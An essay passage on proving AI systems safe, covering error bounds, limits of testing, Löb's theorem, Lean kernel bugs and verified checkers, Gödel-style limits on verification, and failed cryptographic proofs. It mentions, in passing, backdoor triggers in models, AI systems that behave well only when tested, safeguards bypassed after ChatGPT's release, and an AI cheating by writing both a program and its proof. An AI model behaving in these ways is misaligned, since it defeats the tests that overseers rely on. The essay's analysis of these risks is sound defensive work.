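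Defenders of safety proofs can also reply that many useful properties can be proved with hardly any model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens. For the synthesisers, the amount of biology the proof needs depends on how the property is worded. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro had wanted synthesisers that would not run without a proof of safety, and design software that would release only what was provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds estimated that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists have yet to identify much of the genetic material in the human body. Proving that a machine refuses every sequence on a list takes almost no microbiology. Compiling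 the list does require biology, and the machine will still accept a dangerous sequence that isn't on it.

The same gap exists for software. One can prove that a program resists a large class of attacks, because the proof is mainly about the program. Proving that the program will never harm anything else is much harder. An ordinary request to a distant server may trigger an unknown bug there. To rule this out, the world model would have to contain the code of every server the program might contact, including the bugs. The objection from missing models is therefore strong against promises that an AI system will do no harm of any kind, but weak against promises about locks, firewalls and lists.

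Reasoning can show that a narrow guarantee doesn't imply a broad one, and that stating an assumption openly doesn't make it true. But only evidence can show how often an expert audit of a power-grid model misses something that matters, or whether a month spent on a formal model uncovers more dangers than a month of threat modelling. Hatfield-Dodds would spend the month on threat modelling and Ammann on the formal model. To find out who is right, somebody would have to try both methods on the same system and count the dangers each missed.

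## What mathematics says about justifying assumptions

No audit or threat model is likely to make a world model perfect, so it matters how much error a safety guarantee can tolerate. Dalrymple and colleagues give the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ for the guarantee over n steps, where ε is the error rate per step. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee over a million steps is about 0.37, even if the proof is flawless. Raising it to 0.99 requires an ε of about one in a hundred million.

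### Errors that depend on history or on the system

The formula multiplies one factor for each step, which is valid only if ε bounds the chance of an error at each step given everything that happened before it. Suppose a cleaner mops the warehouse floor once during a run of a million steps, at a random moment, and the robot's model leaves out wet floors. Each step has a one in a million chance of being the wet one, but a wet floor is certain to occur during the run, so the guarantee is zero, not the 0.37 that the formula gives. The bound fails because the chance of a wet floor depends on the earlier steps, and after 999,999 dry ones, the last is certain to be wet.

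If ε bounds only the chance of an error at each step separately, the strongest conclusion is that a run of n steps is safe with probability at least 1 − nε. In the worst case, no two errors fall in the same run, so their probabilities add up. When ε is 10⁻⁸, this lowers the guarantee very little, since 1 − nε is also 0.99. Once nε reaches 1, as it does with the cleaner, the bound guarantees nothing. Errors can also bunch together in the same runs, which makes a safe run more likely. If the model has a one in a million chance of containing a wrong formula and is otherwise always right, a run of any length is safe with probability at least 0.999999.

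Both bounds treat ε as a fixed property of the model, but a system that chooses its own actions also chooses which parts of the model it relies on. Suppose a planner searches through a million dangerous plans for one that the model rates as safe, and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly rating each plan as safe, independently of the others. The chance that the planner finds a wrongly rated plan is about 63 per cent. This can happen even if the planner isn't hostile, because it selects plans with good ratings and an error in the model can give a dangerous plan a good rating.

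Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same effect in specifications, where a measurable proxy for harm may agree with people's judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimises for the proxy (Goodhart's law). An ε measured during ordinary operation can therefore be far too low for a system that plans well. Engineers would have to measure it with the planner running, or prove a bound that holds for any plan the planner might pick.

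### What clean tests can establish

The obvious way to find ε is to test the model and count its errors. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is about 3/n. To support an ε of 10⁻⁸, testers need about 3 × 10⁸ trials without a failure. At one step per second, that testing would take nine and a half years, and the resulting guarantee would cover a run of less than 12 days. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Strictly, a change to the system resets the count to zero, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

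Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this kind of arithmetic to aircraft in "The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software" (1993). A common target for flight-critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years on a thousand computers running continuously.

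Redundancy can greatly reduce the testing a system needs if its components fail independently. Two components that each fail once in 10,000 trials would then fail together once in 10⁸ trials, and testers would need only about 30,000 trials of each without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using redundancy this way for cars with several kinds of sensor. Butler and Finelli had already objected that nobody can establish independence by experiment for software, because doing so would take about as much testing as the combined system needs. An experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in 1986 also gave evidence against independence. Students separately wrote 27 versions of one program, and on a million test inputs the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts.

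Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit by a different route in "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (1993). They asked what someone with no initial opinion about the failure rate should believe after seeing a long record without failures. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the probability that n trials without failure will be followed by another n is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is barely above one half when n is large. A million hours without failure therefore justify only about an even bet on another million.

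Prior evidence can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo (2013) studied an assessor who has some confidence that the software contains no faults, but no settled opinion about how often it would fail if it had any. If that confidence is 90 per cent, then after n clean trials the chance that the next n will also be clean is at least 97 per cent, whatever the failure rates in the remaining 10 per cent of cases. With the same confidence, four million clean steps are enough to give a 99 per cent chance that the next million will be clean, whereas the 3/n rule requires 300 million. This is because a system that fails often would probably have failed in testing, and one that fails very rarely will probably survive the next run.

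The 90 per cent confidence needs a basis, and theory is one possibility. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper understanding of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. A machine-checked proof might justify 90 per cent confidence that a compiler has no faults, but it is hard to see what would justify the same confidence in a model of how people behave in a warehouse, where "no faults" would mean that nobody ever does anything the model excludes.

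All these calculations also assume that the trials resemble the system's later use. Dalrymple and colleagues list several ways this can fail. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could hide a trigger in a model, and testers would have no practical way of finding it. An AI system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then, in which case more tests of the same kind would add no evidence.

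### Contradictory axioms and weaker ones

Logic can expose contradictory assumptions without any tests. Suppose one engineer writes the axiom that a robot's sensor always reports the true distance to an obstacle, and another writes that the sensor never reports more than 1.5 m. Each axiom sounds reasonable, but they contradict each other when an obstacle is 2 m away.

Any statement can be proved from such a contradiction. Let P be the statement "an obstacle at 2 m gives a reading of 2 m". The first axiom implies P. It follows that P is true or the robot never hits anybody, because an "or" statement needs only one true half. But the second axiom implies that P is false, so the robot never hits anybody. The same steps prove any other statement, including that the robot hits everybody.

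In 1901, Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the foundations of mathematics. He considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself exactly if it isn't. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes the two remedies that followed within the decade. Ernst Zermelo chose axioms that don't allow such a set, and Russell's type theory makes the expression for it a syntax error.

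A contradiction is the strongest possible assumption, since no situation satisfies it, and a theorem that starts from it covers no situations. Weakening an assumption lets a theorem cover more. A theorem that needs only the grip of a wet floor also covers every dry one, so it is stronger than one that needs a dry floor. It is also harder to prove, because the prover has less to work with, and the conclusion may no longer follow. In computer science, a result's weakest precondition is the weakest assumption from which it still follows. For the robot driving at 2 m/s, it is a braking rate of at least about 1.82 m/s². With this number, the owner knows what braking rate to test for, whereas a proof that assumes 2 m/s² might lead the owner to stop using a safe floor.

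### Gödel, Löb and the trusted successor

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that a consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency if its axioms can be listed mechanically and it can express basic arithmetic. Such a proof shouldn't reassure anyone anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. Confidence in a set of axioms therefore has to come from outside it.

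Martin Löb proved a related theorem in 1955. It states that if a system of this kind can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", then it can prove P. Since a consistent system can't prove every P, it can't prove in general that everything it proves is true. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which P is a contradiction.

In "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff describe a difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for AI. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, from its axioms, that the action serves its goals. It considers building a more capable successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent can't list every action the successor will take, so it would like to argue that any such action will be safe because the successor will have proved it safe first. This argument goes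 from "the axioms prove that the action is safe" to "the action is safe", a step that Löb's theorem restricts. The agent can take this step only for actions it could already prove safe itself, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor.

They examined several ways around the difficulty. In one, each generation uses weaker axioms than the last. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ add the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ do the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, but the line ends after ten successors. Others replaced proof with probability. "Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and comes to trust its own later probabilities, but only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long this takes.

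A less ambitious solution is to inspect every proof. Löb's theorem limits blanket approval of proofs that the agent hasn't seen. If the successor has to submit each proof before it acts, the original agent, or a simple program, can check the steps without assuming anything general about what the successor proves. But the checker must stay in place and examine every action. Mathematicians who use computers have adopted this arrangement.

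### What Lean asks people to trust

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is a proof assistant, a program for writing proofs in a formal language. People or AI systems can produce a Lean proof however they like, because a comparatively small program, the kernel, checks every step. Most Lean proofs use no more than three axioms. Propositional extensionality treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Quotient soundness lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. The axiom of choice lets them pick a member of any non-empty collection, even without a rule for choosing one.

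Lean's command "#print axioms" lists the axioms that a theorem depends on. The list also includes any gap that the author marked with the placeholder "sorry". In a safety proof, the command would show an axiom such as "every floor allows braking at 2 m/s²". But if the engineer puts the same claim into the "if" part of the theorem, it doesn't appear in the list, because the theorem is then proved only on the condition that the claim is true. A reviewer therefore has to read the theorem's statement as well as the list.

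A short list can also make the assumptions look weaker than they are, because the command doesn't list the rules built into Lean's logic, which are assumptions too. Logicians already knew that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent together with infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Lorenzo Bresolin and Marcello Mamino, 2026) shows that the two systems also prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Mario Carneiro, 2026) removes all three axioms and assumes only that every statement is either true or false. Lean's logic can still prove that ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, is consistent, so much of Lean's strength comes from its rules.

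Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean builds in too much. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) points out that Isabelle's logic starts with very little and derives recursive functions and data structures from it. Because these are definitions and not postulates, they can't introduce a contradiction. Paulson quotes Russell's 1919 remark that postulating what we want has "the advantages of theft over honest toil", though he admits that the derivations are hard work.

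A bug in Lean's kernel had prompted his post. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one part of a complicated kind of data type. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", from which anything follows. The mistake was in the program that implemented the rules, and the rules themselves were sound. A separately written kernel, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof, because the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that happened to let the disproof through.

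Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Independent checking evidently works against many bugs, but it is less reliable against an attacker who looks for two bugs to combine.

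Lean now comes with a checker called con-leche and a machine-checked proof that this checker never accepts a contradiction. Anthropic's AI system Claude wrote both under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. By Gödel's theorem, Lean can't prove the consistency of its own logic without a further assumption. As de Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof therefore assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so con-leche isn't fully independent of that kernel. The proof also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into Rust, with a proof that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to occur in both languages to let a false proof through.

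Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without instructions to do so. He still thinks only verified checkers really solve the problem, because AI models have become very good at finding bugs.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of this arrangement came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero and has many consequences for prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read in a day, but the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct within a day.

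They followed four criteria from a blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which had appeared eight days earlier. The first is whether the formal statement means what people think it means. The post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's whole numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The Riemann hypothesis statement had been in Mathlib since before the proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. It states that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

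The second criterion is that the code compiles, which dozens of people confirmed. The third is that the code proves the intended statement rather than a similar one. Volunteers with no access to Alpöge's code wrote a file containing only the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched it. The fourth is that the proof is valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several checkers in different programming languages accepted it, including con-leche and its Rust translation. The checkers worked on an exported copy that couldn't run any code, in case the original contained something malicious.

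Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded some of these checks in detail. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. The copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, so nobody had altered the definition of the zeta function. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. The record also includes checks that gave no verdict, such as one where an older version of con-leche couldn't check the proof because it didn't support one of the data types. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on other computers and searched the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption.

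These checks leave very little doubt about the theorem. They worked well partly because the statement is short and uses definitions from a library on which many other proofs depend. The Xena post describes a harder case, a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them written by AI, and the author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. A safety theorem about a hospital robot would resemble this case more than the Riemann hypothesis, because somebody would have to define patients, medicines and injuries.

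### Evident axioms and useful axioms

In "Believing the Axioms" (1988), the philosopher Penelope Maddy distinguished intrinsic reasons for accepting an axiom from extrinsic ones. An intrinsic reason is that the axiom seems evident to anyone who understands its concepts. An extrinsic reason is that it has good consequences, such as settling open questions or explaining results already established by other means. Few people find it obvious that strongly inaccessible cardinals exist, so set theorists defend them partly by their consequences.

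The same distinction applies to definitions. According to the Xena post, by far the strongest evidence that the 5,600 lines state the classification correctly is that a proof of the statement exists. If somebody had defined one of the groups wrongly, the list would probably have been incomplete or wrong, and the theorem would have been false and so unprovable. This extrinsic reason is a good one because mathematicians already had strong grounds to believe the classification.

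Safety assumptions can have both kinds of support. It is nearly self-evident that a robot can't be in two places at once. A friction model is supported by its consequences when the stopping distances it predicts match measured ones. A definition of harm can be supported in a similar way, if careful people agree with how it classifies cases that its authors didn't have in mind.

The safety theorem is a consequence of the axioms, but it should not count as evidence for them. Mathematicians had independent reasons to think the classification theorem was true. Nobody has such reasons to think a new AI system is safe, or they wouldn't need the proof. If engineers adopt an axiom about human behaviour because the proof fails without it, they are doing what Russell called theft. The failed proof does show which premise they need, and they can then look for evidence that it holds. That evidence has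 to come from consequences that could have turned out differently, such as how people behave when somebody watches them.

### Do theorems rule out verified AI?

Several recent papers use Gödel's methods to argue that there are strict limits on verifying AI. The most prominent, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It concludes that some prompts will evade any set of "guardrails", the filters meant to stop a chatbot from answering harmful requests.

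His proof adapts a version of Gödel's argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Take a blocked prompt x and a number n, and consider the sentence "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". There are infinitely many blocked prompts and only finitely many programs of up to n bits, so the sentence is true for infinitely many x. Suppose a reliable checker could confirm the sentence for some x. A program could then search through all prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirmed the sentence for some prompt, and print that prompt. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, so for large n the search program is shorter than n bits. It would print a prompt that no program this short can print, which is a contradiction. For large n, the checker can therefore never confirm the sentence, even when it is true.

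The argument is sound up to this point, but the unprovable sentence is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail stops it. For example, a chatbot could accept a thousand fixed questions and block everything else. The theorem applies to this chatbot because it blocks infinitely many prompts, yet no blocked prompt can get through. People can separately examine each of the thousand answers to see whether it could harm someone.

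Vassilev also gives a version for real chatbots, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. In one branch of that proof, the sentence about program length is false for every blocked prompt, and he counts the checker's failure to confirm this false sentence as an example of the theorem. He correctly observes that nobody has the resources to test every possible prompt, but that limit has nothing to do with Gödel. NIST (2026) announced the result in June as support for continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. This is good advice, but the long record of successful attacks on chatbots supports it better than the theorem does.

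Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, show that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. They count its reasoning as human-level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

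In the simplest version of their proof, the system's task is to say whether programs eventually stop. They construct a program that asks the system about the program itself, runs forever if the system answers "it stops", and stops otherwise. An accurate system can't answer "it stops", because the program would then run forever. The program therefore stops, and anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can prove this in a few lines, while the system has to abstain. People's advantage over the system comes entirely from assuming that it is accurate. The system could also prove that the program stops if the system is accurate, but it can't prove its own accuracy, for much the same reason that Löb's agent can't approve its own proofs. The result doesn't settle whether an accurate system could handle every program that people actually want to verify, since engineers rarely write programs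 that consult their own verifier and do the opposite of what it predicts.

Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the broadest claims, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He starts from Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that if some programs have a certain behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. He argues that considering only finite machines does not remove the problem. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950), no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, so none can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. The safety of a single finite machine is still decidable in principle, though the computation may be far too long to carry out.

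These theorems concern a verifier that must give the right answer about every program, but a developer needs a proof about only one. Rice's theorem did not prevent the seL4 team from verifying its kernel, for example. The developer can also choose a design that is easy to verify, and a verifier can reject every program it can't prove safe, including some that are safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed system can be verified, and that narrow systems are easier to verify. His example is a system whose behaviour can be described in the algebra of real numbers. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can determine whether any statement in that algebra is true. The claim about the robot's stopping distance is a statement of this kind. But the computing time can grow extremely fast as the formulas get longer.

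His most relevant result is that no algorithm can determine, for every system that rewrites itself, whether a safety property will survive the next change. He concludes that a certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing what it does. He adds that a second AI system can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because the supervisor would need a supervisor too.

However, a system can keep changing safely if it installs only changes that come with a proof that a fixed checker has verified. No algorithm can judge every possible change, but the system doesn't need one because it discards any change without a proof. Gumbau Mezquita fairly counts this sort of proof-carrying code as a sacrifice of generality. The size of the sacrifice depends on how many useful changes are safe but have no proof that anyone can find, and Rice's theorem doesn't settle that. The sacrifice is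 smaller now that AI systems can write 17 million lines of checked proof. The checker and the axioms must stay fixed, though. If the system tries to replace them with others that are just as strong, it faces the obstacle that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described, and someone outside the system has to decide whether to trust the new ones.

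## How assumptions have failed in cryptographic security proofs

Cryptographers have depended on unproved assumptions for decades, and attackers work hard to break them. Most encryption is secure only if some mathematical problem is hard to solve. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) explains that nobody has proved that almost any of the problems in use are hard. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have instead proved that a scheme is secure if the problem is hard. Several of these proofs have failed publicly, each at a different point.

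### How a security proof works

A security proof needs a definition of an attack, a hardness assumption and a reduction. RSA signatures show how they fit together. A bank publishes a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. To sign a message M, the bank computes H(M), where H is a hash function, a public procedure that scrambles any text into a number. It then finds the signature, a number s such that sᵉ and H(M) leave the same remainder when divided by N. Anyone can check s by raising it to the power e. Finding s is easy for the bank, which knows the primes, and apparently very hard for everyone else.

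An attack is defined by a game in which the attacker sees N and e and may ask the bank to sign any messages he likes. He wins if he produces a valid signature on a message that the bank never signed. In the terms used for AI systems, the game is both the world model and the safety specification, because it fixes what an attacker can do and what counts as harm. It leaves out an attacker who steals the bank's computer or measures how long signing takes.

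A hardness assumption is the unproved claim that no efficient method solves a given problem. Here the problem is to find the e-th root of a random number y, again up to a multiple of N.

The reduction proves that anyone who wins the game could also solve that problem. Suppose a forger exists, and a woman who doesn't know the primes wants the root of y. She runs the forger and takes the bank's place. Whenever he asks for the hash of a message, she picks a random s and gives him sᵉ, so she already has the signature, s, if he asks for it later. For one randomly chosen message, she gives him y instead. If he forges a signature on that message, the forgery is the root of y. So if nobody can find such roots, nobody can forge signatures. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published this argument in the 1990s.

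She succeeds only if she guessed which message he would forge. If he computes q hashes, her chance is about 1 in q, so she has to repeat the whole procedure about q times. Cryptographers call such a reduction loose, and it gives a weaker guarantee. By a usual estimate, finding a root takes about 2¹¹² steps for a 2,048-bit N. A forger who needs t steps can compute up to t hashes, so the woman needs up to t² steps. The proof therefore guarantees only that t² is at least 2¹¹², which means that t is at least 2⁵⁶. A thousand computers that each do a billion steps per second would finish 2⁵⁶ steps in 20 hours.

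In 2000, Jean-Sébastien Coron found a better proof for the same scheme. The loss in his proof depends on how many messages the bank signs. If the bank signs no more than 2³⁰, about a billion, forgery takes at least 2⁸² steps, or about 150,000 years on the same computers. With only the older proof, a cautious bank would have needed an N about five times as long.

An attack sometimes exists when a reduction is loose, though looseness alone doesn't imply one. Sanjit Chatterjee, Alfred Menezes and Palash Sarkar gave examples in 2011. Suppose a million people each have a secret 80-bit key and use it to compute a tag for the same message. Finding one particular person's key takes about 2⁸⁰ guesses. An attacker who will settle for any victim can compare each guess with all million tags, and expects a match after about 2⁶⁰ guesses. The standard proof for many users loses a factor of a million, and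 this attack is faster by about the same factor.

### SIKE, a false hardness assumption

SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key over an open line, designed to resist quantum computers. It was based on SIDH, a protocol that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. Each side applies a secret map, called an isogeny, to the same public elliptic curve (a curve whose points can be added together) and publishes the resulting curve. Finding the map from the two curves alone seems very hard. But to agree on a key, each side must also publish where its map sends certain points. SIKE's security therefore required the stronger assumption that nobody could find the map even with this information.

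On July 5, 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its contest for post-quantum cryptography. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) reports that the best general attack then known took about the fourth root of p steps, where p is a prime that sets the key size. For the smallest version, SIKEp434, that is about 2¹⁰⁸ steps.

Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack on SIKE 25 days after NIST's decision. It broke SIKEp434 in about 62 minutes on a single core of an ordinary processor, and an improved program later did it in about ten minutes. The larger versions took about 2, 8 and 20 hours, according to *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022). A smaller challenge, for which Microsoft had offered $50,000, took less than five minutes. Longer keys would not have made the scheme secure, because the time to break it grows too slowly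 with key size.

The attack guesses the secret map a small piece at a time. For each guess, it glues two curves into a two-dimensional object and uses the published points to test whether the object splits into two curves again, which it does when the guess is right. The test relies on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, according to The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC*. Jao and De Feo proposed SIDH 14 years later, and another 11 years passed before anyone used the theorem against it.

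Castryck and Decru mention earlier attacks that used the extra points against versions of SIDH with unbalanced parameters. Those attacks didn't apply to SIKE, whose parameters were balanced, but they showed that the published points leaked information.

### Random oracles, a convenient idealisation

In the proof for RSA signatures, the woman made up the hash values. She couldn't do this with a real hash function, because the forger could run its published code himself. The proof therefore replaces the hash function H with a random oracle, an imaginary box that gives a random answer to each new question and the same answer whenever that question is repeated. In 1993, Bellare and Rogaway recommended proving a scheme secure with such a box and then using a real hash function in its place. No real function is a random oracle, so the assumption is false, and the scheme's security depends on whether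 the difference helps an attacker.

In 1998, Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed that a signature scheme can be provably secure in the random oracle model yet insecure with every real hash function. A simplified version of their argument adds a rule to a secure signature scheme. Before signing a message M, the signer runs M as a program on M itself for a limited time, and reveals the secret key if the output is H(M), the hash of M. If H is a random oracle with 256-bit outputs, each attempt to get the key has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of working. If H is a real hash function, an attacker can send the code of H as M, so that the program outputs H(M) and the signer reveals the key.

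No engineer would add such a rule, so many cryptographers concluded that the idealisation was harmless for sensible schemes. The three researchers disagreed about this and wrote separate conclusions to their paper.

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) gives a more natural example, an attack on a standard proof system that uses a method Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir suggested in 1986. In an interactive proof, a prover makes a claim, such as that a program gives a certain output, and a verifier asks random questions that a cheating prover can't predict. Fiat and Shamir suggested that the prover could compute the questions by hashing what he has already sent. The proof then becomes a file that anyone can check later, and some blockchains use such files to confirm large computations.

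A cheating prover chooses the program he makes a claim about, and has it compute the hash function. The program can then work out the verifier's questions in advance, which lets the prover prepare a false proof that passes. For every hash function, there is a program for which this works. Any program can also be rewritten so that it computes the same outputs but allows false proofs about them. A guarantee for this proof system would therefore have to depend on how the program is written as well as what it computes.

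Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, calls ideal models "bogus" in *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), because they sometimes create confidence in schemes that are totally insecure. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier writes in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* that the result is exciting in theory, but that he doesn't see it leading to practical attacks because the circumstances are still highly contrived. His assessment is reassuring if the people who write the programs are honest, but less so if an AI system writes both a program and the proof about it. If that proof used the Fiat–Shamir method, the system would be in the cheat's position. Lean's checkers avoid the problem by checking every step of a proof.

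### WPA2, a step missing from the model

A phone joining a WPA2 Wi-Fi network exchanges four messages with the access point to confirm that both know the same password and to agree on a fresh key. In 2005, Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues proved that the key stays secret and that each side knows who the other is. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to read a phone's traffic without learning the key.

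The phone installs the key when it receives the third message, and then sends the fourth. If the fourth message doesn't arrive, the access point sends the third again, and the phone installs the same key again. This also resets a counter that makes the phone encrypt each packet differently. An attacker can cause the reset by blocking the fourth message. The phone then encrypts two packets, P₁ and P₂, with the same string of bits K:

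C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K, so C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂.

The sign ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. K cancels out, so an attacker who can guess P₁, perhaps because it is a routine request, can calculate P₂. The problem was even worse on some Android and Linux devices, where the software erased the key from memory after first installing it and then installed a key of all zeros the second time.

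Both properties proved in 2005 still held under the attack. Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that the earlier model didn't cover when a device should install the key. This is a failure of adequacy, because a secret key and a confirmed identity weren't enough to keep the messages private. Manufacturers changed their software so it doesn't reinstall a key already in use. In 2020, Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger proved the repaired protocol secure in a model that included installation, which they knew belonged there because an attack had exploited it.

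### OCB2, an error in the proof

The security proof for OCB2 failed because of an error in its reasoning, not a false premise. OCB2 encrypts a message and adds a tag that reveals tampering. Rogaway published it with the proof in 2004, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that an attacker who saw the encryption of one suitable message could forge another that passed the tag check. The forgery works even if the block cipher inside OCB2, which encrypts one block of the message at a time, is perfect.

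OCB2 XORs each block x with a secret mask m before applying the cipher E. For most blocks, it XORs the result with the mask again, which gives m ⊕ E(m ⊕ x). For the last block, it uses only E(m ⊕ x). The proof relied on a result that covers both formulas as long as the attacker can't obtain both with the same mask. But a forger can take the beginning of a genuine message, alter it slightly and present it as a complete message. The mask from a middle block is then used for the last block, which violates the condition. No published work identified this flaw for 14 years. The standard that included OCB2 dropped it in the next edition. Two related designs, OCB1 and OCB3, don't have the flaw.

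A proof checker such as Lean's would have caught this mistake, because nobody could have completed the step showing that the condition holds. It would not have helped with SIKE, WPA2 or the random oracle, because those proofs could have passed every check.

### Two hypotheses refuted in October 2026

Hardness assumptions also support fine-grained complexity, a branch of computer science largely separate from cryptography that studies exactly how fast an algorithm for a given problem can be. Two of its main assumptions concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two of n places. Textbook methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for all-pairs shortest paths. The assumptions were that no algorithm could lower either exponent, even slightly.

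The 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) hypotheses are both false. They ruled out any exponent below 2 for 3SUM and below 3 for APSP, so even a tiny improvement refutes them. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) solve 3SUM in n^1.9992 steps and APSP in n^2.9995. Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. For a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, and enormous hidden constants more than cancel that saving.

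Researchers had used the hypotheses to explain why they couldn't solve many other problems faster. Some of these problems are equivalent to 3SUM or to shortest paths, and they now have faster algorithms, because a reduction can also turn a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another. One is tree edit distance, which biologists use to compare RNA structures. Problems that are only known to be at least as hard as 3SUM have no new algorithms, but the evidence that they are hard is gone. For instance, it is an open question again whether one can find three points on a line, among n points in the plane, in substantially fewer than n² steps. Some limits on how fast a computer can update the inverse of a changing matrix also lost their support.

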